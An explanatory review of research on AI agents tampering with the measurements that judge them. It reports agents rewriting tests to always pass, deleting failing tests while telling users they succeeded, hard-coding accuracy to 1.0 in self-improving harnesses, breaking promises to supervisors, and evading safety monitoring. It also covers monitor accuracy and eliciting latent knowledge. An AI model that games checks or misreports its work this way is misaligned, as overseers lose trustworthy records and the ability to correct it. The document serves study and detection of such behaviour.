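Across four settings, agents with a free button solved the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. On a second task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the button and 20 of 20 without it.

The agents chose their actions almost at random rather than becoming expert tamperers. They pressed the button on 6% to 27% of steps, compared with 14% expected by chance. This kept their needs low and earned them 93% to 96% of the maximum from the satisfaction signal, but less than half of what they could have earned by solving the task. Metoyer suggests that a nearly random agent already collects most of the signal, and that frequent small rewards from the button then drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. The study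 did not test this explanation.

Metoyer registered predictions in advance, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed. Several of the failures changed the interpretation:

- Metoyer expected that many of the agents that found the goal and later failed would have partly learned the task first. Only 7 of 77 had, so the button mostly prevented learning and did not displace a skill.
- At a cost of 0.1 per press, the prediction was that agents would keep pressing and solve the task in about 3 of 20 runs. They solved it in all 20.
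- In the first task without the button, some agents repeatedly dropped and picked up the key to relieve the same need. Metoyer expected this in 12 of 20 runs of the second task at the fastest growth rate, but no agent was still doing it at the end of training.
- A formula for predicting how often agents would fall into the key loop failed. So did the hypothesis that they fell into it because they had not yet found the goal. Starting them near the goal left 10 of 20 in the loop, compared with 9 of 20 otherwise.

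The other failures concerned a control condition, the size of the bonus, a rescaling step inside PPO (two hypotheses), and whether needs that refill speed up learning.

These agents were poor reward maximisers, which supports Turner's claim that training on reward need not produce a good reward maximiser. But the result is bad news for anyone who hopes to prevent tampering by making it unrewarding. In a simplified version of the grid, a button with no penalty for pressing it was worth only about 0.012 to an optimal agent, yet its presence stopped PPO from learning the task. A small penalty for each press is an easy remedy, but it works only if the company can detect each press.

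### The first shortcut an agent finds

Metoyer's agents started with no knowledge of the world, whereas a language model begins reinforcement learning already able to read and plan, which changes what it tries first. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* by converting the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text. Each environment returns an observed reward and computes a hidden one that measures what the designers wanted.

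One of these environments is about measurement tampering. The agent should water tomato plants, but it can use a bucket that makes every tomato appear watered. Çağatan and Zhao ran four models in this environment for 100 episodes each, with no further training.

| Model | Average observed reward | Average hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
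| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Three of the four models received credit for tomatoes they had not watered. But the prompts didn't mention the goal, the rewards or what the bucket does, so a model could have used the bucket without meaning to deceive anyone. A deliberate reward maximiser would also have come much closer to the maximum observed reward of about 55. The table still shows that capable models carry out the tampering action at the start, so the first condition for learning it is met here. Good behaviour can also be accidental. In another environment, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high safety score because it mistook a tile that shut it down for something to collect and walked onto it.

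Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller Qwen models, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, but none on the tomato environment. Two of the training environments have a gap between observed and hidden reward. In one, the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present. In the other, a boat earns points for crossing arrows on a track, but the intended goal is to complete laps. Neither involves altering a record, but they show how training affects the use of a shortcut that earns reward.

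Before training, the models earned low observed and hidden rewards, without the gap that appeared after training. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model earned an observed reward of about 22 on the boat track by stepping back and forth over one arrow. Its hidden reward was about 0, compared with around 50 for completing laps. On the supervisor task, the 14-billion-parameter model earned an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25, though budget limits cut that run short.

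The agents never discovered the better policy because they found the shortcut first and training entrenched it. Çağatan and Zhao tried to prevent this by giving credit for each step instead of for the whole episode, prompting the model to consider unexplored regions, and letting it see ten past steps instead of two. None of these changes prevented the outcome, although the prompt delayed it. A bonus for varied behaviour had no effect when small and produced incoherent text when large.

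For a company with a writable database, then, what an agent learns first may matter as much as the size of the incentive. An agent that learns to repair machines before it edits the status field may keep repairing them. But if it overwrites a field by chance in its first week, training may never make it good at repairs.

### Cheating that spreads to new tasks

None of the experiments so far really tests Turner's objection, because the agents repeated actions that training had already rewarded. Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, looked for tampering that training had not rewarded. They trained versions of Anthropic's Claude on a series of tasks with increasingly serious ways to cheat. The first rewarded flattery, and a later one let the model mark checklist items as complete without doing them. They then gave the trained model access to the code for its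 own reward.

The model rarely edited its reward function. Published counts range from 8 to 45 cases in roughly 33,000 trials, or at most about one in 700. Any such case is evidence against the strictest version of the objection, because the model had never been rewarded for making that edit. But a model that reliably pursued reward would not have left the function alone in more than 99% of trials.

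Later experiments produced tampering far more readily by giving the model a direct way to do it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) lets a model in training write to the environment that evaluates its code. The model learns to rewrite the test function, replacing the checks with print statements so that the test always passes. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives a model 103 programming problems whose tests are deliberately wrong, so a correct program fails. The model can pass by storing the expected answers, which exploits the tests but leaves an accurate record of whether the outputs match. It can also make the program exit before any test runs, which corrupts the record.

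In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained a model on coding environments from the company's production systems that they knew to be exploitable. After the model learned to cheat on the tests, it also behaved worse in unrelated situations, including by attempting sabotage and cooperating with malicious users. Developers can partly reduce this spread by telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable there, so that cheating no longer means defying them. *Shallow Beliefs* tried to get the same protection by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but this did not work.

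In both the Anthropic study and *Shallow Beliefs*, the researchers gave the model hints about the available cheats. This is a sensible way to study the consequences of cheating without waiting for a model to discover it, but because the hints help the model meet the first condition, the experiments can't show how often it would do so unaided. The spread from cheating to sabotage also doesn't show that the model wants reward, since sabotage that earns no reward is hard to explain as reward-seeking. The model may instead have learned something about what kind of system it is.

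### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model whose goal is to do good work behaves the same as one whose goal is a good grade whenever the grader rewards good work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what the models believed about the grader. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

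Researchers trained two copies of a model, each on its own set of thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In the first copy's documents, the automatic grader rewards a compact way of writing loops in Python, while users prefer the ordinary way. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then write code. If the first uses compact loops much more often than the second, the model is following the grader rather than users. The documents have to give the grader and users opposite preferences, because a model trained only on what the grader rewards may treat that as what users prefer too.

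Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to follow the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of those three against each other instead, the results changed comparatively little between checkpoints. The increase was clear on two of the team's four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

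They then used documents about honesty. In the test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the model believes the grader rewards completing the task | Promise broken when it believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewards. The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended heavily on which behaviour it expected to score well. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies figures in a regulatory report. That test is close to the repair agent's situation because the model must choose whether to write a false record.

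One training run can't establish the cause of the growth. There was no parallel run with tamper-proof grading, so the growth could come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from records the model could exploit. The late checkpoint might also have absorbed the documents better, though Højmark and colleagues checked this and several other explanations and found none adequate. Most of the tests used short programming tasks.

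A second comparison by Højmark and colleagues gives more direct evidence about the cause. They took two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with unit tests, both of which had learned to edit the test files, and compared each with its original version. On the loop-writing test, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The researchers' documents never mentioned editing tests. Training that rewarded tampering had therefore made the models more responsive to a grader's wishes, even on a trivial choice about how to write a loop.

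This is compatible with Turner's mechanism, but hard to reconcile with the view that reward strengthens only task-related behaviour. The pizza eater who thinks "this will be so rewarding" becomes more motivated by reward because the reward strengthens that thought. Turner expected such thoughts to be uncommon in early training, and acknowledged not having analysed systems that begin as pretrained language models. Those systems have already been trained on text about rewards, graders and tests. Some of the written reasoning from the o3 checkpoints is about what the grader will check, and when that reasoning leads to a higher score, training strengthens it too.

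A model can respond to a grader's preferences without being a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, which requires giving up the task for the reward. A model gives up nothing by writing a different kind of loop, and in the promise test the grader's preferences matched the task.

The model that comes closest to a reward optimiser is one that Anthropic trained on purpose. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026) describes how the company trained a model the size of its Opus models on 80 production environments that it knew to be exploitable. In simulated tests, the model tampered with its reward, carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tried to evade safety monitoring, but it behaved well where there was no clear grader. One would expect this pattern from a model that pursues reward, but not from one that has picked up a few bad habits or become malicious in general. The researchers selected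 the environments because they rewarded cheating, so the result shows that such training can produce a model like this, but not that a typical training run does.

Turner's argument therefore remains a good reason not to infer that a system seeks reward just because it was trained on rewards. But it now looks too optimistic as a prediction about language models trained where tampering is rewarded. Such a model could also come to pursue something other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motivations are at least about as plausible and carry different risks.

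More training with an accurate grader may not remove the problem, because a reward-seeking model would get full marks from that grader too. Developers can at least stop rewarding tampering by finding the training environments where it works and fixing or removing them. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had renewed its efforts to do this, and that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance.

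## How often do current agents alter the tests, logs and scores that judge them?

Nobody has measured how often AI agents tamper with measurements across all the work they do. Published rates of related misbehaviour range from under 1% to over 80%, largely because the studies count different things and divide by different totals. Most studies count "cheating" or "reward hacking", which includes gaming and plain rule-breaking as well as measurement tampering. The studies that come closest to counting tampering cover software work, where an agent's actions leave a full trace.

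### Cheating that leaves the record accurate

Agents can cheat often without tampering with any records. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited all 1,518 runs individually. In such tasks, an agent proves that it has broken into a system by submitting a hidden string of text called a flag. When the prompt did not forbid cheating, 37.1% of the passes involved it. Agents searched the internet for published solutions, read flags from the evaluation's own files, and probed the software container for clues. These actions altered no records, and the score correctly showed that the agent had submitted the right flag, so the agents were gaming the metric.

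Earlier audits of Cybench, a standard set of such tasks, had found far less cheating. Kouremetis cites one that found it in 3.4% of successful runs and another, by NIST, that found it in 0.3% of all logs. NIST's percentage includes failed runs, but that explains only part of the gap. In the new study, agents passed 41.5% of the time on average, so cheating in 37.1% of passes comes to about 15% of all runs, roughly fifty times NIST's figure. The models and methods also differed. NIST searched old logs with an automated tool and had people confirm each case, which guards against false alarms but not missed cases. The UK government's AI Security Institute presents its own monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor can also miss cases.

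Researchers can avoid relying on unreliable judges by planting hacks that a program can detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adapts a set of coding tasks so that each contains such a hack. This makes the count more reliable, but the rate then depends on which hacks the researchers planted, and is little evidence of how often agents encounter such opportunities in ordinary use.

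Some models cheat far more often than others. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate is 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash as 62.8%.

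This measure also covers much more than tampering. It counts agents that tamper with the scorer, reach a goal in a way that undermines it, or cross a boundary they should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The space was actually freed, so no measurement was false. A model could therefore score 62.8% and seldom tamper with a scorer. The models' ranking is more informative than their scores, because every model faced the same scenarios and the scores depend on how tempting those scenarios are.

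The research organisation METR published a collection of reviewed examples called MALT in October 2025. It contains 10,919 transcripts of agents from 21 models doing software and research tasks. In 103 of them, an agent tried to bypass or ignore the task's constraints without any prompting to misbehave. METR found these by looking for anomalous scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and running automated classifiers. People then reviewed every case.

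In one example, the agent had to speed up a script for training a model. It skipped the training and linked the reference model's file in place of the result. A comparison of the two files would correctly find no difference, so this is closer to gaming than to tampering. In another, the agent wrote its own training examples although the task forbade hand-written ones, which breaks a rule without falsifying a measurement. METR also describes models that try to get around strict measurements of their code's running time instead of writing faster code, which can be measurement tampering. The label "generalized reward hacking" covers all of these, so not all 103 cases are tampering.

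These counts also don't give a rate. METR warns that its search methods make the frequencies meaningless as base rates. The 103 confirmed cases are about 1% of the 10,919 runs, but that total includes 1,505 runs in which METR had instructed the model to misbehave. Another 8,229 runs are only presumed benign, and METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. That is roughly 490 runs, nearly five times the number of confirmed cases.

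MALT is more useful for testing monitors. The best language-model monitors caught 80% to 90% of the misbehaving runs while wrongly flagging 5% of the benign ones. Letting the monitors read the agent's reasoning made little difference for reward hacking, probably because this kind of cheating has to appear in the code.

### Deleted tests in ordinary coding work

Evaluations show what agents do on tasks that researchers set. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the AI research organisation Transluce, instead covers about 8,600 real coding sessions. Roughly 5,000 came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's own staff.

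In one session, the agent had to update a project's integration tests, which check that the parts of a program work together. One test kept failing, so the agent removed it. The agent noted the removal in its reasoning but told the user "Integration Tests Converted", with a tick. Deleting the test is measurement tampering, because the remaining tests can all pass while the fault is still there. The message to the user is a separate problem, because it overstates success in words and would have done so even if the agent had left the test alone.

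In another session, an agent found type errors in a set of test files. Instead of fixing them, it wrote a loop that added an instruction to test files across two directories telling the type checker to ignore them, so the checker reported no errors.

A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged each session against a written rubric. Under the rubric, an agent commits "monitor evasion" if it deletes a failing test, marks it as skipped or loosens what the test checks, unless the user knowingly agreed. Fixing an incorrect test doesn't count, provided the test can still catch the faults it was written for. During development, a second model argued against each verdict of severe misbehaviour, and the researchers revised the rubric where the two disagreed.

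Severe monitor evasion, meaning evasion that was flagrant or had serious consequences, appeared in 1.9% of the public sessions (about 95) and 0.0% of Transluce's own, or about 1.1% across both collections. Monitor evasion also includes actions that don't falsify test results, such as skipping a code review or merging changes without approval. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives no separate rate for deleted or disabled tests.

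That rate could also be higher than 1.9%, because the figure leaves out milder cases and the study lists the deleted integration test as an example of a different category, overselling. One user accounts for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's sessions had explicit review rules for the agents to break. An agent can evade a check only where there is one, so the rate per session partly depends on how many checks people set up.

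Many cases were also hard to judge. Agents often said a test was safe to leave out because it concerned unrelated files or was already failing, but they seldom checked, and the researchers often couldn't check without the whole codebase. The sessions show that agents disable tests in real work and suggest that severe cases are uncommon, but the true frequency is unknown.

### Agents that rewrite their own scoring software

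A coding agent that deletes a test interferes with one check on one project. A self-improving agent can interfere with more, because its job is to edit its harness, the software that runs a model, gives it tools, scores it and records what it did. The agent proposes changes to its harness, runs the changed version on some tasks, scores it, selects which versions to keep, and repeats. The files it edits may include the code that computes and stores the score.

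*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) begins with an example in which most of the edits in one round are harmless, but two lines replace the overall accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it to disk. The file then shows a perfect score, though the agent is no better at its tasks. If the selection step reads that file, the changed version will score at least as high as every version that records its real accuracy. Its descendants would inherit the two lines, and the selection step could no longer use the recorded scores to tell good changes from bad ones.

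The August 2026 audit classifies each case in two ways. One is where in the loop the problem occurs:

- execution, which runs a version of the agent;
- evaluation, which turns its output into scores;
- selection, which decides what to keep;
- recording, which stores versions, results and decisions;
- propagation, which passes material on to later rounds.

The other is which of seven obligations the edit breaches. Only some breaches amount to measurement tampering.

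| Obligation | What has to hold | Is a breach measurement tampering? |
|---|---|---|
| Representational fidelity | A record matches the event or value it represents | Yes, if it shows a false success |
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it | Sometimes; the metric may just be a bad one |
| Procedural integrity | A calculation or decision follows its set procedure | Sometimes; it may be reward-function tampering |
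| Access boundaries | The agent uses only what it has permission to use | Not by itself |
| Protected artifacts | A protected file or state keeps its required contents | Yes, if the file is a test or log that then shows false success |
| Provenance | A result is linked to the run and version that produced it | Yes, if a version gets credit for another's success |
| Completeness | Every required item is present | Yes, if failures are missing from the total |

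The overwritten accuracy is a recording problem that breaches representational fidelity.

An auditor must be able to apply both labels by comparing the code before and after the edit, so neither label depends on the model's intent or on whether the edit raised its score. This makes the labels easier to apply, but ordinary bugs also count. A logging error that loses half of an agent's successes breaches completeness, as does one that loses half of its failures. The labels therefore make "harness tampering" broader than measurement tampering, and broader than the paper's own description of it as a shortcut that raises measured performance without a real gain.

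### How good are the auditors?

Real changes to a harness have no reliable labels showing which ones are tampering, so Wang and colleagues created labelled examples. They took recorded changes from three self-improving systems and had a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, insert one to five pairs of edits into each. Each pair has a tampered edit and a harmless one, in the same place and with the same apparent purpose. For example, the harmless edit might round a score to three decimals when saving it, while the tampered edit rounds it up to 1. The model's prompt included real cases of tampering that people had identified.

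The evaluation set has 1,765 examples in which the auditor judges whether specified lines are tampering, and 1,801 in which it has to find the tampered lines itself.

| Auditor | Accuracy when shown the lines | Tampered edits it found itself | Harmless edits it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 89.1% | 79.0% | 6.2% |
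| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 59.8% | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 53.7% | 48.2% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained on seeded edits | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% |
| Random guessing | 49.6% | 7.6% | 8.5% |

The last two columns need to be read together because the small Qwen model found 83.4% of the tampered edits after training but also flagged nearly as large a share of the harmless ones. A flag from it is therefore very weak evidence of tampering. A simple classifier that relies on the words in the code reached only 56.2% accuracy, which suggests that tampered edits are hard to identify by vocabulary alone.

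The researchers chose Luna for the real runs. It is less thorough than Sol, but one pass through the second test cost about $8 with Luna and $244 with Sol.

### What the audit found in five systems

Luna then examined the public records of four self-improving systems and of ScientistOne, an automated research system. ScientistOne's agents edit their workspaces and shared settings, though the system doesn't evolve its own harness.

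| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Total findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 145 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 425 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 166 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 17 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 21 |

The kinds of findings differ by system. In HyperAgents, 59% concern evaluation code, and in DGM, 30% concern recording. DGM also has the clearest sign of false records, as 27% of its findings (about 45, or one for every three iterations) are breaches of representational fidelity. Many of the findings may not be measurement tampering, since the largest group in AFlow (48%) concerns provenance and half of those in HyperAgents concern procedural integrity.

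This breakdown is less reliable than the totals. Luna found the tampering and named the right obligation in only 46.0% of the seeded edits. When it did find the tampering, it named the right obligation about 61% of the time.

### How the auditor's errors affect the rates

It is tempting to correct the rates with Luna's error figures. If Luna detects tampering 74.9% of the time and raises a false alarm 6.3% of the time, and x is the true share of tampered iterations, then

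observed share = 0.749x + 0.063(1 − x).

For ADAS, the observed share is 0.846, which gives x = 1.14. A share of 114% is impossible, so the correction must be wrong. The error figures describe single edits, but an iteration may contain dozens of edits and counts if even one is flagged.

Suppose an iteration has m harmless edits and no tampering, and Luna wrongly flags each one with a 6.3% chance, independently of the others. The chance of at least one finding is

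1 − 0.937ᵐ.

The chance of at least one false alarm is 18% for three such edits, 48% for ten and 73% for twenty. False alarms could therefore account for AFlow's whole rate if each of its iterations contained about three such edits. The same explanation would require about twenty per iteration for HyperAgents and about twenty-nine for ADAS.

This calculation probably overstates the problem, because the seeded harmless edits were designed to look like tampering. Rewording a prompt should cause fewer false alarms than changing how a score is saved. The ADAS findings also don't look like independent false alarms. At a 6.3% false-alarm rate, 29 edits would produce about 1.8 findings per iteration, but Luna reported 1.12, and the findings are spread more evenly than they would be by chance. Perhaps ADAS makes the same kind of questionable edit nearly every time, or Luna tends to report one problem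 whenever it is asked to look for problems.

The share of Luna's findings that are correct also depends on how common tampering is. The seeded edits come in pairs, so about half of them are tampered. If only 50 of 1,000 real edits were tampered, Luna would find about 37 of them at its measured error rates and wrongly flag about 60 of the other 950, so most of its findings would be false. If 500 were tampered, more than nine in ten findings would be correct.

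Luna missed a quarter of the seeded cases, so it could also have missed some real tampering. It could miss a larger share in real runs if a system's own edits are subtler than the ones GPT 5.6 Sol wrote. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of Luna's findings on real changes by hand. Using the rates to estimate how often each system tampers would require the share of Luna's findings that hold up under such checks for that system.

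The audit is good evidence that self-improving systems make such edits in real runs, since people had already identified some by hand. It is much weaker evidence that 84.6% of ADAS's iterations contain tampering, or that ADAS tampers more than four times as often as AFlow. A system that makes larger changes gives the auditor more to flag, so the share of its iterations that get flagged rises even if each edit is just as trustworthy.

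### Does the tampering last?

Wang and colleagues traced the ancestry of the best agent at each iteration and counted the findings it had inherited. In the two systems with long runs, HyperAgents and DGM, the final best agents had inherited an average of 5.2 and 3.5 findings, respectively. Some of these findings dated from the first ten iterations and remained at the end of runs of 80 to 100. The averages were 1.0 for ScientistOne and 0.3 for AFlow, whose runs were much shorter, and several of AFlow's final agents had no findings in their ancestry. The public records of ADAS don't show which version descended from which.

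One would expect this if tampering helped a version win selection, as it would for the agent with the fixed accuracy of 1.0. But it would also happen if nobody ever removed old edits. Harmless edits and those Luna flagged by mistake stay in a lineage too. To show that selection favours tampering, one would have to compare the selected lineages with the discarded ones. Either way, anyone who wants to use the final agent has the same practical problem, because its record of improvement may depend on scoring code that changed along the way.

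### Incident reports and the records nobody has studied

AI companies see far more of their models' behaviour than outsiders do, and some now publish individual cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary procedure for disclosing such cases and included six reports from the previous six months. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) describes them as cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data. Made-up data can be a false record in the strict sense if people use it to judge the model's work, because the figures no longer depend on anything that happened. Hiding a mistake may only overstate success in words. The six reports show that the behaviour occurs, but outsiders can't estimate its frequency from them because OpenAI chose which cases to disclose and nobody outside the company knows how many runs they came from.

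Almost all of this evidence is about code. None of these studies measures how often agents interfere with physical sensors or falsify entries in a business database during ordinary use. Zhang mentions an internal OpenAI agent that hacked a production database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but it did so to cheat on an evaluation. There is therefore still no published tampering rate for cases like the hypothetical repair agent with a writable status field.

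Tampering is easier to study in coding partly because an auditor can often reconstruct what happened from the transcript and the files. In equipment repair, by contrast, a ticket marked "repaired" looks the same whether or not the machine works, so someone has to inspect the machine.

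## Why is detecting tampering a question about what the model knows?

Inspecting every machine would defeat the purpose of keeping records. But an agent that plans a false record has often worked out what the record will show and why, so the model may already represent the fact an inspector would look for. Roger and colleagues therefore treat detecting measurement tampering as a special case of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the report.

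Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mainly on AI alignment theory. Their main example is sensor tampering.

### The vault and its predictor

A building called the SmartVault protects a diamond. It has many locks, motors and other devices, which can work together in ways too complicated for the owner to follow. The owner watches the diamond through a camera and leaves the devices to an AI, which works like this:

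1. A predictor takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video it expects the camera to show next.
2. People judge how good the predicted videos look, and another model learns to predict their judgements.
3. The AI searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best.

The search compares actions by the video they would produce, whether or not the diamond is still there. Suppose locking the doors gives a 90% chance of a video that shows the diamond in place, and feeding the camera an old recording gives a 99% chance. The search picks the recording, even though nobody trained the AI to deceive.

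To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a robber has taken it, the predictor has to take the recording into account. In this sense, it "knows" about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues look for a feature of the model's calculations that reliably tracks a fact and helps the model predict accurately. They don't define knowledge formally, and they consider only plain facts, such as whether the diamond is in the room.

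"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" recommends installing many independent sensors but not relying on them. A capable enough AI might fool every sensor, and an owner who has to keep adding sensors to guard against their own AI is in an unstable position. The report's preferred approach is to ask the predictor whether the video shows what is really happening.

### Two reporters with the same score

To question the predictor, people could add a reporter, a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers in ordinary language. They can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will also answer honestly when a stronger AI does something nobody understands.

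Training a reporter to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" could produce either a direct translator, which answers from the information inside the predictor, or a human simulator, which gives the answer a person would reach from the video and the list of actions.

| Case | What the camera shows | Correct answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: no robber comes | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
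| Training: a robber takes the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| Training: a robber takes it and tapes a crooked photograph over the lens | An obvious photograph | No | No | No |
| In use: a robber takes it and the camera receives a perfect fake | The diamond | No | No | Yes |

If there are 10,000 training cases like the first three, both reporters answer all of them correctly. Training only compares their answers with the labels, so it doesn't favour either reporter. But if the people who write the labels overlook the photograph in 20 cases, the human simulator makes the same mistakes and still matches every label, while the direct translator matches only 9,980, so training favours the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter.

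The two reporters reach their answers differently. Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the person each use a Bayes net, a graph of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's graph might record what is at each point in space, while the person's has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's graph and translates its location into the person's terms. The human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, then uses the person's graph to infer an answer from them.

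Real neural networks are messier than this example, which doesn't show that training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. They reject a method if they can describe one plausible case where it fails, because they want methods that still work when AI systems are far more capable than people. So their counterexamples are stronger evidence that a method isn't guaranteed to work than that it isn't worth trying on current systems.

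Just asking a language model may work when people could work out the answer themselves. Roger and colleagues doubt that it would work reliably when the model can extract more from the data than people can. The text that models learn from contains many examples of what people believe about diamonds, but none of anyone answering a question that takes superhuman understanding. A prompted model is therefore likely to answer with what people would think.

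### Attempts to rule out the human simulator

One proposal is to get labels from someone who knows more than the observer. A human operator runs the vault, tries to fool the observer, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nobody tampered. A reporter that copies the observer gives a wrong answer in training, while the direct translator gives the right one.

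But training could instead produce a reporter that simulates a more careful person, who checks all 100 vulnerabilities. This reporter matches the operator's labels but misses an attack that depends on something no person knows, such as an obscure property of transistors that corrupts the computer's memory. AI assistants could teach people more, but training an AI to explain such things might take far more computation than training the predictor.

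Another proposal is to penalise the reporter for computation. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so the direct translator only has to find the result, while the human simulator has to work through a person's whole picture of the world. But translation may take more computation as the predictor grows. Suppose simulating a person always takes a billion steps and translation takes one step for each variable in the predictor. Translation then takes a thousandth as many steps as simulation if the predictor has a million variables, but 10,000 times as many if it has ten trillion.

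Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample weaker than the others. Simulating a person also gets harder as the person's reasoning gets harder, whereas the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. A penalty might therefore work if the training cases required enough difficult reasoning, but the researchers had no way to guarantee that.

The third proposal uses the order of the predictor's calculations. The predictor calculates what happens to the diamond before it generates the final video. A direct translator can answer from the earlier calculations, while a human simulator seems to need the video, so a penalty for reading later stages should favour honest answers.

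In the counterexample, a robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the robber has rigged the camera, the owner is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the robber will take it. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as either the diamond is certain to be safe or the owner is certain to believe it is can therefore answer sooner than an honest reporter, so the penalty favours the dishonest one.

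None of the report's proposals passed this test, though several made dishonest reporting harder. In 2021 Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 50% that a worst-case solution exists. Over the next year, ARC almost exclusively pursued the approach it then considered most promising, which was to study why a model's predictions agree with each other.

### When records agree for a different reason

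Suppose a vibration sensor, a power meter and the customer's report all indicate that a machine works. In the trusted set, which contains the examples where people can rule out tampering, they do so because the machine was repaired. In other cases, the agent may have forged all three. A supervisor sees the same results either way, but a model that predicts those results may use different internal computations in the two cases.

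Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Alignment Research Center, 2022) proposes a way to look for this change of route. Researchers first use examples without tampering to find an explanation of how the predictor's internal calculations produce the regular pattern, such as several cameras that all show the same diamond. Then, when the predictor outputs that pattern for a new case, they check whether the same explanation accounts for it. If it doesn't, they treat the case as possible tampering.

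The image of a diamond on video normally stays the same because light keeps reflecting from the same stable object. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image still doesn't change, but now that's because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. Ordinary anomaly detection might miss the swap because the video looks normal. Mechanistic anomaly detection could in principle catch it, because it looks for unusual calculations inside the model.

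A regularity can have several normal causes, so the detector needs a rule for which ones to accept. Christiano's rule uses a small number ε that is larger than the probability of tampering in the training examples. Any set of causes that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the successes could be the complete set of legitimate causes. The detector flags a new success if at least one such set doesn't explain it.

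Suppose new fuses account for 70% of the successful repairs in the trusted set, new cables for 29.5%, and a rare recalibration for 0.5%. With ε at 1%, fuses and cables are enough, because they cover 99.5% of the successes. That set doesn't explain successes from recalibration, so the detector flags every recalibrated machine. With ε at 0.1%, every acceptable set must include recalibration, and the false alarms disappear. A company can choose the lower figure only if it is sure that tampering caused fewer than one in 1,000 of the trusted successes.

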